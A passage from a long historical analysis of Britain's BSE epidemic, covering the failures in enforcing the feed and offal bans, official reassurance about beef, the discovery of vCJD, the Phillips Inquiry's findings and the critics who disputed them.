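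Every dose in the experiment infected at least one calf, and the curve falls slowly, so diluting contaminated material in a feed mill led to more infections over this range of doses. One gram of brain fed to one calf would cause an expected 0.7 infections. If the same gram were divided among 1,000 calves, a milligram each, the curve predicts about 80. That figure may be well off, because the low end of the curve rests on one infected calf out of fifteen. But even if the true risk at one milligram were only 1 in 100, the expected number of infections would be ten.

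Smaller doses also made infections harder to detect, because the disease took longer to appear. In the fitted model, the average incubation period is about 50 months at a dose of 100 grams, 66 months at one gram and 101 months, or more than eight years, at a milligram. Most cattle do not live that long. A mill that spread traces of brain through its feed would have infected more animals than one that delivered the same brain to a single farm, but a smaller share of them would have lived long enough to show symptoms.

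In the illustration above, with 10 milligrams for each of fifty calves, the curve gives about ten infections. The real number could be lower, because the experimental calves swallowed their dose at once, while calves at a trough would have eaten theirs in tiny daily portions, and nobody knows how far such portions add up. Rendering also removed some infectivity in most systems. If the dose were a tenth as large, the curve would still give four infections. Konold and colleagues note that the incubation periods of the real epidemic match single doses of between 100 milligrams and one gram, which suggests that many cattle ate doses in or near the range where this kind of contamination is dangerous.

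It is less clear how early scientists understood that low doses mattered. In a manual for the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, Wilesmith later wrote that the importance of low doses "had been recognized early in the course of the epidemic", but the paper cited for this appeared in 1994, six years after the ban. Scientists may well have suspected it before then, but any such suspicion did not change the feed rules in the meantime.

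### A ban that inspectors could not enforce

Even if MAFF had understood the point about dose in 1988, it would still have needed a way to detect contaminated mills. Local authorities were responsible for enforcing the feed ban, but MAFF gave them no guidance on how to do it. Inspectors had no power to take random samples, and they could not see contamination inside a conveyor from the outside.

They also had no test that could show whether a feed sample broke the ban. An analyst with a microscope might find bone fragments in cattle feed, but pig protein was still a legal ingredient, so bone alone did not prove a breach. A test had to identify which species the protein came from, after a renderer had cooked it and a mill had mixed it with a dozen plant ingredients.

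MAFF's scientists worked on an ELISA, a test in which antibodies attach to a particular protein and an enzyme then produces a colour, starting from methods for identifying the species of a piece of meat. Angela Browning, a junior agriculture minister, explained the delay in a written answer (Hansard, 6 June 1996). The antibodies also reacted with plant material in the feed, and the scientists had great difficulty purifying their raw material to prevent this. When they began trying the test on farm samples in June 1994, they found that it reacted with further ingredients they had not tried before. They had reason to be cautious, because a false positive could have led to the prosecution of an innocent miller, but they did not trust the test enough to start checking feed mills until mid-1995, seven years after the ban took effect.

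The offence was badly matched to the problem because a prosecutor had to prove that someone had knowingly used or supplied the forbidden protein. That might have worked against a merchant selling off old stock. But accidental contamination at mills, which infected more cattle, was barely an offence because the mills did not know it was happening.

The trade did little to make up for this. The feed manufacturers' association wanted to protect its members from prosecution, although it was better placed than any inspector to find out which mills ran pig and cattle feed through the same machines. The Inquiry concluded that the industry as a whole "does not emerge from the BSE story with credit". That is fair to the firms that knowingly sold banned feed, but harsher on the rest, because they could not test their feed any better than MAFF could and nobody had told them that a gram of infected material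 was enough to infect a cow.

The Inquiry faulted Keith Meldrum, MAFF's Chief Veterinary Officer, for not thinking hard enough about contamination in the mills when the government imposed the ban, according to *BSE: Chief vet didn't consider risks* (Driver, 2000). Meldrum had taken up the post that same year, 1988, which is some excuse for the first version of the ban but less of one for the six years that followed.

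### The offal ban for animals

Keeping the infectious parts of cattle out of all animal feed was another way to make shared mills safe. A little cattle meal in a calf's ration would matter far less if the meal contained no brain or spinal cord.

The 1989 ban on specified bovine offal (SBO) in human food left abattoirs with material to dispose of, and renderers could lawfully turn it into feed for pigs and poultry. In September 1990, after researchers had infected a pig by injecting it with BSE, the government banned SBO from all animal feed. Driver also attributes this ban to the fear that offal in pig and poultry feed would contaminate cattle feed at the mill. If Driver is right, someone had correctly identified this danger less than a year after the human food ban took effect.

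Officials wrote the measure in haste, however, and the Inquiry called it "unenforceable and widely disregarded". Minced SBO looks much like other minced offal, and rendering turns both into brown powder. Even once the ELISA worked, it could show only that a powder contained cattle protein, which was legal in pig feed, and not whether that protein came from brain or from trimmings. The material could be checked only at the abattoir, while someone could still recognise a spinal cord. Compliance there depended on workers separating the material by hand and on local authorities watching them do it. An abattoir that let some of its SBO into the ordinary waste saved money and ran little risk.

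Infected tissue therefore kept passing from abattoirs through renderers and feed mills back to farms, and thousands more cattle caught BSE in the early 1990s. Each ban was supposed to limit the damage if the other let infected tissue through, but both did so at the same time. Gaps in the feed ban therefore did more harm than they would have if the offal ban had worked.

### The repairs of 1994 and 1995

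In 1994 the European Community banned all mammalian protein from ruminant feed. The ban included pig protein, which had never been shown to carry BSE to cattle, but the wider rule was much easier to enforce because analysts no longer had to establish whether the protein in a calf's ration came from pigs or cattle. Testing at British mills followed in 1995, as a European decision required.

In April 1995 the government also moved abattoir inspection from local authorities to a single national agency, the Meat Hygiene Service. Revised rules the same year required abattoirs to stain SBO with a bright blue dye, so that an inspector further down the line could see whether it had gone into the wrong skip. The dye was a simple remedy for the weakness of the 1990 ban, and using it had never depended on a laboratory test or on knowing the infectious dose.

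The Inquiry found that the stricter rules and inspection had an immediate effect, but too late for thousands of animals. Mills could still legally use mammalian MBM in pig and poultry feed, so it could still contaminate cattle feed made in the same buildings. The government banned mammalian MBM from all farm animal feed in April 1996.

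## 1990 to March 1996: reassuring the public and finding the human cases

In May 1990 vets in Bristol found a spongiform encephalopathy in a pet Siamese cat. Cats do not catch scrapie, the sheep form of the disease. If this cat had caught its disease from food, the agent in cattle could infect a species that the sheep agent could not. In that case, two centuries of people eating lamb without apparent harm were even weaker evidence that beef was safe.

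A single cat might have had a rare feline disease that nobody had looked for before, but vets found dozens more cases over the following years. *'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000*, Van Zwanenberg and Millstone's critical history for the European Environment Agency, treats the cats as the most significant sign in the early 1990s that BSE did not behave like scrapie. Pet food makers had seen the possibility sooner. One of the government's advisers, who also did private work for the industry, had recommended that they stop using bovine offal. The same history argues that ministers banned offal from human food in 1989 partly because they did not want the industry to act first.

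The cat alarmed the public, and some education authorities took beef off school menus. On 16 May Acheson, the Chief Medical Officer, said that everyone, including children and hospital patients, could safely eat British beef. The same day John Gummer, who had succeeded MacGregor as Minister of Agriculture, offered a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of the press. France, West Germany and Italy then briefly blocked imports of British beef. On 7 June Gummer told MPs that beef from British cattle was "perfectly safe" and that clear scientific evidence supported this.

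His scientific advisers had been more cautious. That spring the government had set up the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), under the virologist David Tyrrell, to advise both MAFF and the Department of Health. In May SEAC told policy-makers that they could not justify saying categorically that there was no risk to humans. Also in 1990, it drafted a paper for the Chief Medical Officer on the safety of beef. Members wrote that some offal outside the ban had occasionally shown low levels of infectivity, and that no scientist could give an absolute guarantee of safety. Officials in both ministries suggested changes, and the MAFF official who passed the paper to ministers told them that the "most potentially inflammatory" passages had been removed.

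Van Zwanenberg and Millstone also argue that MAFF chose advisers who were likely to accept its approach. That may be true, but SEAC's advice in May 1990 was properly cautious. In this case, the caution was left out when the advice was presented to the House of Commons.

### What the public did not hear

"Beef is safe" can mean either that cattle with BSE cannot harm people, or that infected cattle may be dangerous but abattoirs remove the dangerous parts before anyone eats the meat. In 1990 scientists could defend only the second claim, and only if abattoir workers removed the listed tissues properly. Ministers and chief medical officers often left out that condition, so listeners could reasonably conclude that BSE was harmless and the offal ban was an optional precaution.

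Officials also kept saying that there was no evidence that BSE could infect people, usually without adding that such evidence would take years to appear. Suppose an official in 1990 thought there was a one in ten chance that BSE could infect humans. The lack of human cases should have left that estimate at about one in ten, because cases were very unlikely to have appeared by then even if BSE could infect people. Doctors knew from kuru that a human TSE can take decades to cause symptoms, and people had eaten most of the infected beef only in the previous few years.

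Some evidence was missing because nobody had looked for it. MAFF could have examined the brains of a random sample of apparently healthy cattle at abattoirs, which would have helped show how many infected animals people were eating. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone write that the laboratories had the capacity for such a survey and that it would have been fairly cheap. Britain did not run one until 1999, and then only on cattle that farmers could not sell for food. MAFF also kept the Public Health Laboratory Service, the national body for tracking new diseases, out of BSE policy. The Chief Medical Officer for Wales later explained that officials feared its involvement would look like an admission that people were at risk.

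### Why officials believed their own message

The Phillips Inquiry concluded that ministers had not lied to the public and that the great majority of those who handled BSE believed it did not threaten human health. When the Inquiry asked witnesses whether BSE had changed what they ate, all but a handful of the more than 270 who replied said it had not. They answered years later, and some had reputations to protect. Even so, their answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that insiders privately feared beef while recommending it to everyone else.

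Their sincerity is only a partial explanation, because accepting a small risk in one's own food does not show that the risk is zero, and SEAC had told the government that it could not claim zero. Most officials understood that the risk was remote and unproven, but they "did not trust the public to adopt as sanguine an attitude", according to the Inquiry, as quoted in The Independent's *Portrait of a nation fed a diet of reassurances*. They expected journalists and dissenting scientists to seize on each new finding as proof of danger.

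Officials had some reason to fear a public scare. A food scare could ruin farmers. Manufacturers also used cattle material in some vaccines, so a scare about BSE might have led parents to refuse to vaccinate their children, causing certain harm to avoid an uncertain one. These were reasons to explain the risk carefully, but officials tended to release only what would keep people calm, an approach whose "object was sedation", the Inquiry wrote.

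### How reassurance weakened the rules

In February 1990 the Institute of Environmental Health Officers, whose members enforced the rules in slaughterhouses, told MAFF that workers were contaminating the meat on cattle heads when they removed the brain. It proposed cutting the meat off the head before opening the skull. Agriculture ministers had qualms about the existing practice and considered banning it. A senior official in MAFF's Meat Hygiene Division advised against any amendment because it would fuel debate about BSE and lead to demands for similar action on spinal cords, then on nerves and lymph nodes, which nobody could remove from a carcass.

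The official's reasoning followed from the public position. Ministers had said that beef was perfectly safe, so any new rule implied that they had been wrong, and people would ask why it went no further. If ministers had said that beef carried a small risk, they could have introduced the rule as a way to reduce it. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone think that candour about the remaining risk would have made cheap precautions easier to introduce. Nobody can test that, and candour in the week of the Bristol cat might have cost the beef trade dearly. But in the head-meat episode, officials turned down a precaution because of how it would look, and the cost to abattoirs was apparently a lesser concern.

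Inspectors and slaughterhouse workers heard the same reassurances as everyone else. MAFF maintained that the offal ban was not scientifically necessary, although the ban depended on the care these workers took over each carcass. A representative of the enforcement staff later said they had got the message that there was probably no problem, so the rules seemed "a bit of window dressing". On unannounced visits in 1995, government officers found that 48% of abattoirs were breaking the offal rules.

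A breach could be anything from improperly stained waste to a spinal cord left in a carcass, so the 48% does not measure how much infected tissue reached food. Weak powers and divided local control also contributed to the breaches. Still, the government relied on the offal ban to make beef safe while telling the people enforcing it that beef was safe anyway.

### Mechanically recovered meat

To halve a carcass, a slaughterman saws lengthwise through the backbone, cutting into the spinal cord, which a worker then removes by hand. When MAFF consulted on the offal rules, some people warned that small pieces of cord could lodge between the vertebrae, and others worried about mechanically recovered meat because much of it came from the spine. Officials discussed the danger in September 1989 and noted how easily they might have to concede that tissues outside the proposed ban were dangerous too.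 According to the minutes, they agreed not to raise the matter.

SEAC considered slaughterhouse practices in 1990 and did not call for a ban on recovered meat. Officials took this to mean that the experts had considered scraps of spinal cord and were not worried about them. But some members had assumed that abattoirs removed the whole cord, as the law required, leaving no scraps. Because both views implied that no new rule was needed, neither side had reason to notice the misunderstanding.

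The safety of mechanically recovered meat depended on how much spinal cord stayed in the bones and how little of it could infect a person. SEAC's scientists could discuss the infectious dose, although nobody had data for humans, but they were not the right people to judge how much cord was left on a backbone at the end of a busy shift. A meat inspector could have told them, or MAFF could have sent someone to examine a few hundred carcasses and weigh the cord left in each. Instead, MAFF treated SEAC's advice as covering both questions.

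Chen and Wang's estimate of the late-stage cattle eaten between 1990 and 1996 works out at about 35,000 to 40,000 a year. If British abattoirs killed about three million cattle a year, an assumed round figure, then about a dozen in every thousand were at this dangerous stage. An average batch of recovered meat contained scraps from about 1,000 cattle, so it would have included bones from about a dozen late-stage animals. The number in a given batch could be much higher or lower, depending on how many old dairy cows went into it.

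Recovered meat was also a small product. Chen and Wang estimate it at 5,000 tonnes a year, about half of one per cent of British beef production of roughly a million tonnes. Banning the use of backbones would have cost the industry little directly, but officials had identified an indirect cost in 1989. A ban would have drawn attention to nervous tissue that butchers could not remove from ordinary cuts.

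In 1995 government vets found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that inspectors had passed as fit for food. This was evidence that some SEAC members had made a wrong assumption, and the committee advised the government to stop the recovery of meat from cattle backbones. The government did so in December 1995, more than six years after the September 1989 meeting.

### The CJD Surveillance Unit

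The government did take one important precaution in case its reassurances were wrong. Southwood's working party had recommended watching for changes in CJD, and in May 1990 a national surveillance unit opened in Edinburgh under the neurologist Robert Will. The unit began looking for a human disease before any case existed, and most people in government did not expect it to find one.

Neurologists around the country referred suspected cases to the unit. Its staff also collected death certificates that mentioned CJD, examined patients, and used a standard questionnaire to ask relatives about the patients' diet, work and medical history. If the family agreed to a post-mortem, the neuropathologist James Ironside studied the brain. Because the unit recorded every case in the same way from the beginning, it built up a description of ordinary CJD in Britain that might help it recognise a new form.

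Counting CJD cases would probably not have revealed the new disease. Ordinary CJD killed roughly 30 to 50 people a year in Britain in the early 1990s, and chance can move a number that size up or down by six or seven from year to year. In 1995, three people died of what doctors later recognised as vCJD, too few to show in the total. Better diagnosis was also raising the count, because doctors tend to find more cases when they know someone is collecting them.

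It was also unclear which patients to watch. CJD in several dairy farmers attracted attention between 1993 and 1995 because farmers had been close to infected cattle, but their illness looked like ordinary CJD, which usually strikes in the sixties and kills within about six months. The important cases were a few patients in their teens, twenties and thirties who had no special connection with cattle. They often had depression or anxiety before any clear neurological sign, and many lived for more than a year. The first of them to die was Stephen Churchill, aged 19, in May 1995.

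The strongest evidence came from the brains of these young patients, where Ironside found large, widespread deposits of abnormal prion protein, each surrounded by holes like the petals of a flower. Ordinary CJD did not produce this pattern. By March 1996 the unit had ten cases, all in people under 42. Researchers in France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands had been looking for CJD by similar methods since 1993 and had found no such cases, which counted against the suggestion that the disease was old and the unit was just the first to look carefully. The cases were also in the country whose people had been most exposed to BSE through food, but ten patients were too few to prove that BSE was the cause.

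### January to March 1996

The unit's suspicions grew over several months. SEAC heard about the unusually young patients in January and February 1996, while the unit was still examining brains and ruling out other explanations, such as inherited CJD. Officials had reasonable grounds to doubt the link at this stage, but they could still have planned what the government would do if the unit confirmed it. Neither ministry drew up a plan, which could have settled in advance which cattle to keep out of food, who would pay farmers, what to tell other European governments and how to explain the risk to parents. The Independent reported from the Inquiry's findings that MAFF and the Department of Health were still failing to work together properly in February.

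In March Will and Ironside showed SEAC the brain findings, and the committee accepted that this was a new disease. Ministers had only days to respond. On 20 March Stephen Dorrell, the Secretary of State for Health, told the House of Commons about the ten cases and said SEAC thought the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the offal ban of 1989. For years ministers had cited the committee's scientific advice when asked about beef, and the committee had now advised that beef had probably killed people.

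The Minister of Agriculture, Douglas Hogg, announced the same day that licensed plants would have to debone beef from cattle over 30 months old before it could be sold. The age limit reflected BSE's long incubation period, which made younger animals much less likely to have infection in the brain or spinal cord. Deboning did not satisfy shops or their customers, and within about two weeks the government replaced the plan with a ban on using any cattle over 30 months old for human food.

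On 27 March the European Commission banned Britain from exporting beef to any country, ending a trade by then worth £700 million a year. The MAFF official who argued against the head-meat rule had warned that a ban on splitting backbones would gravely damage that trade. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone cite an estimate that the market for British beef, at home and abroad, shrank by 36% in real terms in the twelve months after the announcement.

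## 1998 to 2000: what the Phillips Inquiry concluded, and who disagreed

The Labour government that took office in May 1997 announced a public inquiry into BSE on 22 December 1997. Ministers asked it to establish how BSE and vCJD had emerged in the United Kingdom and what the authorities had done about them up to 20 March 1996, and to judge whether that response had been adequate, "taking into account the state of knowledge at the time" (BSE Inquiry archive site, 2000). Lord Phillips sat with June Bridgeman, a former senior civil servant, and Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, a Cambridge professor of pathology.

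The three members and their staff worked through about 3,000 files and questioned 333 witnesses over 138 days of public hearings, which ended in December 1999. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone put the total, including witnesses who gave evidence in writing, at more than 600. The government published the sixteen-volume, 3,200-page report on 26 October 2000.

The Inquiry thought most of the people who dealt with BSE had done so creditably. It approved of the feed ban, the slaughter of sick cattle and the offal ban as sensible responses to what scientists then knew. It criticised the government for adopting some measures late and taking too little care over how they would work in a mill or an abattoir. Officials took five months to put the announced offal ban into law, and more than six years to act on the danger of mechanically recovered meat.

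The Inquiry attributed much of this to officials' beliefs. Most did not expect BSE to kill anyone, so they treated the protections for human health as insurance against something that would not happen and did not check them closely. Nick Brown, the Minister of Agriculture, told the Commons in February 2001 that the Inquiry had also found that the desire for a "culture of deregulation" made weak enforcement worse (Hansard, 2001).

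Brown said the report documented "institutional and political failure up to the highest levels". That sounds much harsher than the Inquiry's own opinion of most of the people involved, and Brown was a Labour minister describing a Conservative government. But the Inquiry's findings support both views, because it judged the policies mostly sound but often poorly carried out.

The Phillips Inquiry cleared the government of lying to the public, and it cleared MAFF of having a policy of favouring farmers over consumers. Critics have attacked the finding about MAFF more than any other.

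### The review that nobody carried out

*The Politics of BSE* (Packer, 2006) describes a cattle trade that extended beyond butchers and renderers to head-boning plants, hunt kennels, gelatine makers and knackers, who collect dead farm animals. Richard Packer was MAFF's most senior official from 1993 to 2000. Drug makers also used cattle tissue and serum, and cosmetics firms used cattle extracts. MAFF was responsible for feed and meat, the Department of Health for medicines, and the Department of Trade and Industry for cosmetics.

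The Inquiry found that people had repeatedly asked for a single review of every route by which cattle material reached humans, but nobody did one. Such a review would have listed each product, the tissues that went into it, the number of animals in a batch, the heat or chemicals used in processing and the body that enforced the rules. Officials could have collected nearly all of this by visiting plants and asking questions, without understanding prions.

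Chen and Wang estimate that, after the offal ban, the dorsal root ganglia beside the spine made up about 95% of the nervous tissue that still reached food from each infected carcass. No rule covered the ganglia. The review might have found this, and a reviewer could have noted that scientists had not yet measured how infectious the ganglia were.

Poor communication made a review more necessary. Brown told MPs that, according to the Inquiry, ministers and officials had relied too heavily on advisory committees without always telling them fully what was happening in practice. The SEAC members who assumed that abattoirs removed the whole spinal cord lacked this kind of information. A review would have taken time and staff, but the minutes of September 1989, in which officials agreed not to raise the danger of recovered meat, suggest that some of them were also wary of what it would find.

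### Legal powers for known hazards

The Inquiry found that Parliament had written the legal powers for known hazards. They worked well enough when scientists could name a disease or contaminant and describe its effects. Before 1996, BSE was a definite danger to cattle but only a possible danger to people, so ministers had to fit their precautions into laws designed for other problems. The 1981 rendering order, for example, dealt mainly with salmonella. The feed ban gave inspectors and prosecutors little power over accidental contamination.

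Van Zwanenberg and Millstone point out that in 1979 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an official advisory body, recommended minimum processing standards for renderers because recycled animal waste could spread disease. The Conservative government elected that year withdrew the proposed regulations as unnecessary. The regulations probably would not have stopped BSE, because in the Edinburgh trials only cooking under steam pressure removed all detectable scrapie, and nobody in 1979 had a reason to require that of every plant.

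British exports of MBM to other member states rose from 12,553 tonnes in 1988 to 25,005 tonnes in 1989, after Britain had banned its farmers from feeding ruminant protein to their cattle. In the summer of 1989 the European Commission asked Britain to ban the exports. Britain refused, and the Commission asked each country to ban imports instead. Some did so quickly, but Portugal took much longer. The Commission later said that it had lacked the legal basis to impose a ban itself, which the European Parliament disputed.

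The Inquiry concluded that uncertainty can justify action. That principle has little effect if a statute requires proof first, so the law has to let ministers act on reasonable suspicion. But that power would also let a minister ruin a trade over a false alarm. An expiry date is one protection against this, and the government originally set the feed ban to lapse at the end of 1988 unless ministers renewed it.

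### Eight lessons

Van Zwanenberg and Millstone count 160 lessons in the Inquiry's report, and the government responded to 167 recommendations. Many concern only cattle and meat, but the eight lessons below apply more widely. They follow from the Inquiry's findings, but the selection, wording and numbering are not the Inquiry's.

1. **When feedback takes years, a control must be tight from the first day.** The feed ban leaked at the mills, and the cases that pointed to the leak did not build up until about 1994.
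2. **Find out how small a dose does harm.** MAFF assumed that a cow had to eat a substantial amount of infected material, when a gram or less was enough.
3. **Map every pathway.** Mechanically recovered meat went into burgers for years because nobody checked how much spinal cord stayed on the bones.
4. **A rule needs a test, an enforcer and powers.** MAFF began checking feed mills with a laboratory test in 1995, seven years after the feed ban.
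5. **Revisit the assumptions behind reassuring advice.** Officials went on quoting the Southwood working party's word "remote" after a cat with a spongiform encephalopathy had cast doubt on the comparison with scrapie.
6. **Tell enforcers and the public the reasons and the uncertainty.** Abattoir inspectors who heard that beef was safe anyway took the offal rules for window dressing.
7. **Uncertainty can justify action, and the law must allow it.** Farmers could sell cows with BSE for beef until August 1988, while ministers had no proof that the meat was dangerous.
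8. **Waiting for reports of harm misses slow harm.** The count of sick cows left out the far larger number of infected ones that farmers sent to slaughter looking healthy.

At the Royal Society in April 2001, Lord Phillips emphasised animal disease surveillance, strong veterinary epidemiology and open communication with the public, according to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *The BSE Inquiry* (2001).

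Some of the lessons are harder to follow than they look. Researchers had to watch calves for up to twelve years to find the harmful dose of BSE, so MAFF could not have waited for the answer in 1988. The practical lesson is to assume that a trace may be enough to cause harm until someone has shown otherwise. Acting on that assumption is expensive, as is making a control tight from the first day, and the money is wasted if the hazard turns out not to exist. Anyone who learns only from BSE will underestimate this cost, because the BSE hazard was real.

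### Did MAFF favour the industry?

MAFF had a duty both to promote farming and the food industry and to protect people from hazards in food. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone regard this double role as the root of the failure. They argue that the two aims were contradictory, that MAFF achieved neither, and that it put beef sales ahead of public health while claiming to be prudent. They find it difficult to reconcile the Inquiry's own evidence with its conclusion that MAFF did not favour producers.

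Their best evidence dates from February 1988. Officials had recommended that the government slaughter cattle with symptoms and compensate the owners, partly because the public would blame the government if BSE later proved dangerous to people. MacGregor, the minister, refused, and his private secretary recorded why. He wanted to know where the money would come from. Sugar beet growers had been using a similar argument to ask for compensation, and the ministry had publicly rejected it. He also thought that action would make exporters' position "much worse, not better".

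The letter shows that budgets and trade influenced a decision about whether people would eat diseased cows. The decision protected the interests of the Treasury and the export trade as a whole. The letter does not show simple favouritism towards farmers, since those with sick cows would have received the money. MAFF had no medical opinion to weigh against budgets and trade, because it did not consult the Chief Medical Officer until the following month.

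Two other decisions bear on the charge. MAFF considered banning ruminant protein from all animal feed but rejected the idea because renderers would have lost their main market, pig and poultry feed. In June 1988 Meldrum, the Chief Veterinary Officer, admitted privately that nobody knew whether pigs could catch the disease. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone also say that MAFF chose tissues for the offal ban because they were easy to remove and worth little, and left out liver, which was valuable. The point about liver is weaker because comparison with other TSEs suggested that liver carried only low levels of infection. Brain and spinal cord were both cheap and very infectious, so a list based on science alone might have looked much the same.

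Other evidence supports the Inquiry's view. The feed ban ended renderers' sales to cattle farmers, and the offal ban went further than Southwood's working party had recommended. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone reply that meat and pet food companies were about to give up offal anyway. That may explain the timing of the offal ban, but a ministry devoted to its industry could have let the companies act on their own.

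The Inquiry's conclusion was about MAFF's policy, but a ministry can be biased without having a policy of bias. The Independent's *The unhappy legacy of a beef encounter* noted that Lord Phillips had cleared ministers of cynically risking lives, and asked whether "a predisposition towards their own people" had nevertheless played a part. It probably did, because MAFF officials dealt regularly with farmers, renderers and exporters, who could tell them what a new rule would cost, while the people who might fall ill did not yet know they were at risk. Officials could be honest and still give too much weight to the costs they knew about. This explanation fits the record better than either deliberate favouritism or complete neutrality, and it fits best for the period before June 1988, when MAFF had no independent advice.

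Experience elsewhere in Europe gives some support to the idea that the structure mattered. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone cite a study of national BSE policies that found governments with both duties in one institution, such as Ireland's, were generally less cautious than those that divided them, such as Austria's. But Ireland also had more BSE and a much larger beef export trade to protect, so the division of duties may explain only part of the difference.

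In 1997 the European Parliament concluded that the Commission had consistently put the free movement of goods within the internal market above human and animal health, the kind of finding that the Phillips Inquiry declined to make. Until 2000 the Commission's departments for agriculture and for industry and the internal market had the main responsibility for BSE, so the Commission had a conflict of interest much like MAFF's. This verdict on the Commission cannot settle what MAFF intended. Still, the meal exports of 1989 are hard to reconcile with the view that Britain did not favour its producers, at least where the cattle and consumers were foreign.

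### Precaution and proportion

Several former ministers told the Inquiry that their approach had been extremely precautionary. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone disagree. They describe a range of options in early 1988, from slaughtering almost the whole national herd, which would have cost £12 billion to £15 billion, to removing only visibly sick cows from the food supply. Vets recorded about 1,200 such cows in 1987 and the first half of 1988, and farmers sold most of them for people to eat. Buying them all would have cost about £1.5 million.

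Economists approach the same choice by comparing costs with expected benefits. Aldy and Viscusi (2013), in *Risk Regulation Lessons from Mad Cows*, call the British response a "major policy disaster" and criticise officials for dismissing the risk. They see a good case for regulation, because shoppers cannot see or smell BSE in beef and cannot learn from experience when vCJD takes so long to appear. But they insist that governments estimate each rule's benefits and costs, since a bad rule can do more harm than the problem it addresses.

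Such an estimate would have depended heavily on the worst case, as a rough calculation shows. For a government willing to spend £1 million to prevent one death, buying the 1,200 sick cows was worthwhile if it would prevent at least 1.5 deaths on average. Aldy and Viscusi put the number of vCJD deaths worldwide at about 200 by early 2013. Chen and Wang estimated that people in Britain ate about 280,000 cattle in the late stages of infection, which works out at about one death for every 1,400 animals. At that rate the 1,200 cows would have caused a little under one death, fewer than the 1.5 needed to justify the scheme. This probably understates the benefit, because people ate these cows before the offal ban, when the brain could still go into food.

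Nobody knew the eventual toll in 1988, and as late as 1999 one prominent estimate ran up to a million deaths. If a million people had died, the same 1,200 cows would have caused about 4,300 of those deaths. An official who gave that outcome a 1 in 2,000 chance would have expected the scheme to prevent about two deaths, enough to justify it. Slaughtering the whole herd would have been justified only if the chance of a million deaths was more than 1 in 100, even if slaughter could have prevented every death, including those from beef people had already eaten, which was impossible.

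So precaution and cost-benefit analysis recommend the same thing for cheap measures if the official doing the analysis admits that a disaster is possible. They differ over very expensive measures, where the decision depends on a small probability that nobody can measure. Aldy and Viscusi ask whether governments should plan for the upper bound of a risk or use a more balanced estimate, and they have reason to be wary of upper bounds, since the early forecasts of human deaths proved very inaccurate. The Inquiry gives little help with this question because, as Van Zwanenberg and Millstone note, it concentrated on procedures and was reluctant to comment on whether policies were proportionate.

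Aldy and Viscusi also criticise the American government. When one beef company, Creekstone Farms, wanted to test its cattle for BSE at its own expense to satisfy foreign buyers, the US Department of Agriculture forbade it, and the company's legal challenge failed. The standard tests detect infection only late in incubation, so a negative result from a young animal proves little. But Aldy and Viscusi see no sound economic reason to stop a firm from giving buyers information they ask for.

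### The cut-off date and the question of blame

Packer makes the opposite objection. He accepts that officials made mistakes but says that the Inquiry misread some of the evidence and that the popular story of lies and cover-ups is false. He thinks the hearings showed that secrecy was not an issue, apart from one incident in 1987. In late 1999 draft notes for a ministerial speech used BSE as the leading example of official secrecy, and MAFF persuaded the Home Office to remove the passage.

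Packer has a point if secrecy means suppressing documents. But the Inquiry's evidence also includes the 1990 SEAC paper on beef, from which officials cut the most alarming passages before it reached ministers. Packer writes that scientists thought BSE "unlikely to have implications for human health", then, a few lines later, that policy-makers worked in a world where people believed it posed no threat. Officials and ministers had made the same jump from "unlikely" to "no threat" in the early 1990s. Packer also had his own record to defend, because he ran MAFF for the last three years the Inquiry examined.

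He divides his own book at 20 March 1996, partly because that day's announcement changed the whole basis of policy and partly because the Inquiry's remit ended there. The most expensive decisions came later, so the Inquiry did not cover them. In 1998 the agriculture departments expected to spend £4.2 billion on BSE between 1996 and 2001, mostly on compensation to farmers and businesses and on support for the slaughter and rendering industries. The Inquiry studied a period when the government did too little, and did not examine whether the later spending bought a sensible amount of safety or may have gone too far.

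The Inquiry was instructed to judge people by what they could have known at the time, which fairly protected them from hindsight. But MAFF was partly responsible for what it did not know. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone write that an important experiment, feeding cattle scrapie-infected rations to see whether they would get BSE, did not begin until 1996, and that MAFF was very reluctant to give infected brain material to leading American scientists. A department can look reasonable by the Inquiry's standard partly because it did not try hard to learn more. The Inquiry did call for better coordination of research, but its remit made delays in research look less serious than delays in acting on what was known.

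In the 2001 debate the Labour MP Eric Martlew passed on a question from the parents of Victoria Lowther, an early victim, about why no former minister or official was standing trial. By then 86 people had died. Brown replied that the report listed the failings of individuals but did not blame any one person for the tragedy. The Inquiry had rejected the evidence of two former Cabinet ministers on communication between departments and on contingency planning. A separate review considered the criticisms of serving civil servants. Brown told MPs that he had deliberately not read it because discipline was a matter for the heads of departments.

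The Inquiry had good reasons for restraint. Most of the officials had followed the advice they received, and no one person caused the misunderstanding over spinal cord, for example. Witnesses may also speak more freely when they do not expect to be punished. But a finding that the system failed does not require any individual to answer for it, and the MP Paul Tyler said that farmers and the families of victims felt bitterly betrayed because nobody in office at the time had apologised or explained the misleading answers given to Parliament.

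Ferguson-Smith told a science festival in Glasgow in 2001 that the report was in danger of becoming a "£26m doorstop" because few people would read something so long, according to the trade news site Just Food. He also said there was evidence that one or two of its lessons had not been learned. Britain was fighting another livestock epidemic that year, foot-and-mouth disease.

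## 1996 to 2026: the rebuilt controls and the long follow-up

From 1 August 1996 it was a crime in Britain to keep mammalian MBM on any premises where people made, stored or used livestock feed. The government had banned feeding the meal to farm animals in April, and the August rule made that ban enforceable. Since 1988 prosecutors had struggled to prove that a miller had knowingly let ruminant protein into cattle feed, but now an inspector only had to find the meal on the premises. Pig and poultry feed no longer contained it, so there was far less of it to contaminate cattle feed made in the same mill.

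The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) took over from MAFF in 2001. Britain completed its own feed controls in August 1996, according to Defra's *Livestock feed controls review for England and Wales* (2025). Inspectors from the Animal and Plant Health Agency (APHA), which now runs the Weybridge laboratory, still sample the feed chain for prohibited animal protein.

### Keeping older cattle out of food

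To apply the over-30-months rule, an abattoir needed to know only an animal's age, which staff could judge from its papers or teeth, so the rule did not depend on workers removing the spinal cord cleanly. The government bought the older cattle that farmers could no longer sell for food, and contractors killed and destroyed them. These made up most of the 4.4 million cattle slaughtered by the end of 2000, and nearly all of them were healthy. The Food Standards Agency, an independent regulator that opened in 2000, judged the rule out of proportion to the remaining risk. In November 2005 the government replaced the rule with testing but permanently barred cattle born before August 1996 from food.

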